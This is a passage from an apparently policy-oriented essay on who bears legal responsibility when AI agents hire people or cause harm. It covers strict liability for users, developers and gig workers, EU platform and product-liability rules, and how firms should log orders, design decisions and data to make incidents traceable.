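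Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and would make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for large-scale harm to society. Courts could also judge a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as in Australian law, so prosecutors would not need to find one guilty manager. Krook rejects punishing the AI itself because a user could open a new account and start another copy.

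Strict liability makes sense for users and developers, because they can choose the agent, limit its budget and buy insurance, but it seems a mistake for hired workers. Somebody who earns $25 for delivering a parcel can't inspect the agent's plan or control it. Krook notes that if the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only identifiable person, which gives the police an incentive to hold the worker responsible. Strict liability would make the worker legally responsible even without fault, creating a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they don't control. A duty to ask questions about obviously suspicious tasks, such as receiving a large transfer of money for a stranger, would be fairer.

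Platform law may not help these workers either. The EU directive counts a business as a platform only if it organises the work and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. On a site like RentAHuman, the customer's agent may do all of this while the site only lists the task. A court might still decide that the site organises the work, but lawmakers could settle the question by making the person or company behind the agent answerable for its orders.

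### Records that make a decision traceable

Under any account of responsibility, an investigator needs a good record of who ordered an action, who could have refused and what each of them knew at the time.

| Question | What to record | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it? | The person or program that gave the order, the software version, and who set the rule it followed | RentAHuman labelled listings "human" even when programs had posted them |
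| Who could refuse? | Who had authority to stop the action, how many seconds they had, and any penalty for refusing | A dispatcher has 10 seconds to veto a choice that takes 40 to check |
| What did each know? | What each screen showed, how old the data was, and which messages arrived | The air traffic controller in Zurich did not know that the computer had ordered a climb |

A useful record of the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin would include the question, the answer, the pictures the remote assistant saw, how long those pictures took to arrive, and the software's estimate of whether the bus's signals were on. Anyone assigning blame would need the pictures to tell whether the assistant was careless or had a poor view, and the estimate to tell whether the software should have flagged the answer as doubtful.

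Firms should record design decisions as well as commands. At Überlingen, recordings from the cockpit and control room could show what people said that night, but the case against the managers depended on how they had staffed the night shift. A firm should keep a dated note of who approved each staffing level, time limit and disabled alarm, and what warnings they had received.

The AI Act generally requires firms to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires one year for data on software-based safety decisions and five years for the history of safety software versions. But under the Product Liability Directive, a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A worker who sues after two years could find that the company has lawfully deleted the most useful log. After a reported injury or near miss, the firm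 should keep the related records until the time for claims has passed.

The company that holds the log may also be the defendant. To guard against tampering, it could send an outside body a checksum of each day's records, which would reveal later changes without disclosing what the records contain. Access also needs limits, because a minute-by-minute record of what each worker saw and did is a powerful tool for discipline. A sensible rule would let investigators open the log after an incident but bar its use in routine performance reviews.

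When a job is split among strangers, each task should carry a job number and the verified identity of a person or company behind the agent. The marketplace could keep the identity private unless a court or the police needed it. In the flower-shop case, the number would link the question about the employee's working hours to the parcel delivery, and both to the customer who ordered them. The courier's record would contain only an address and a time, which is good evidence that the courier knew nothing else.
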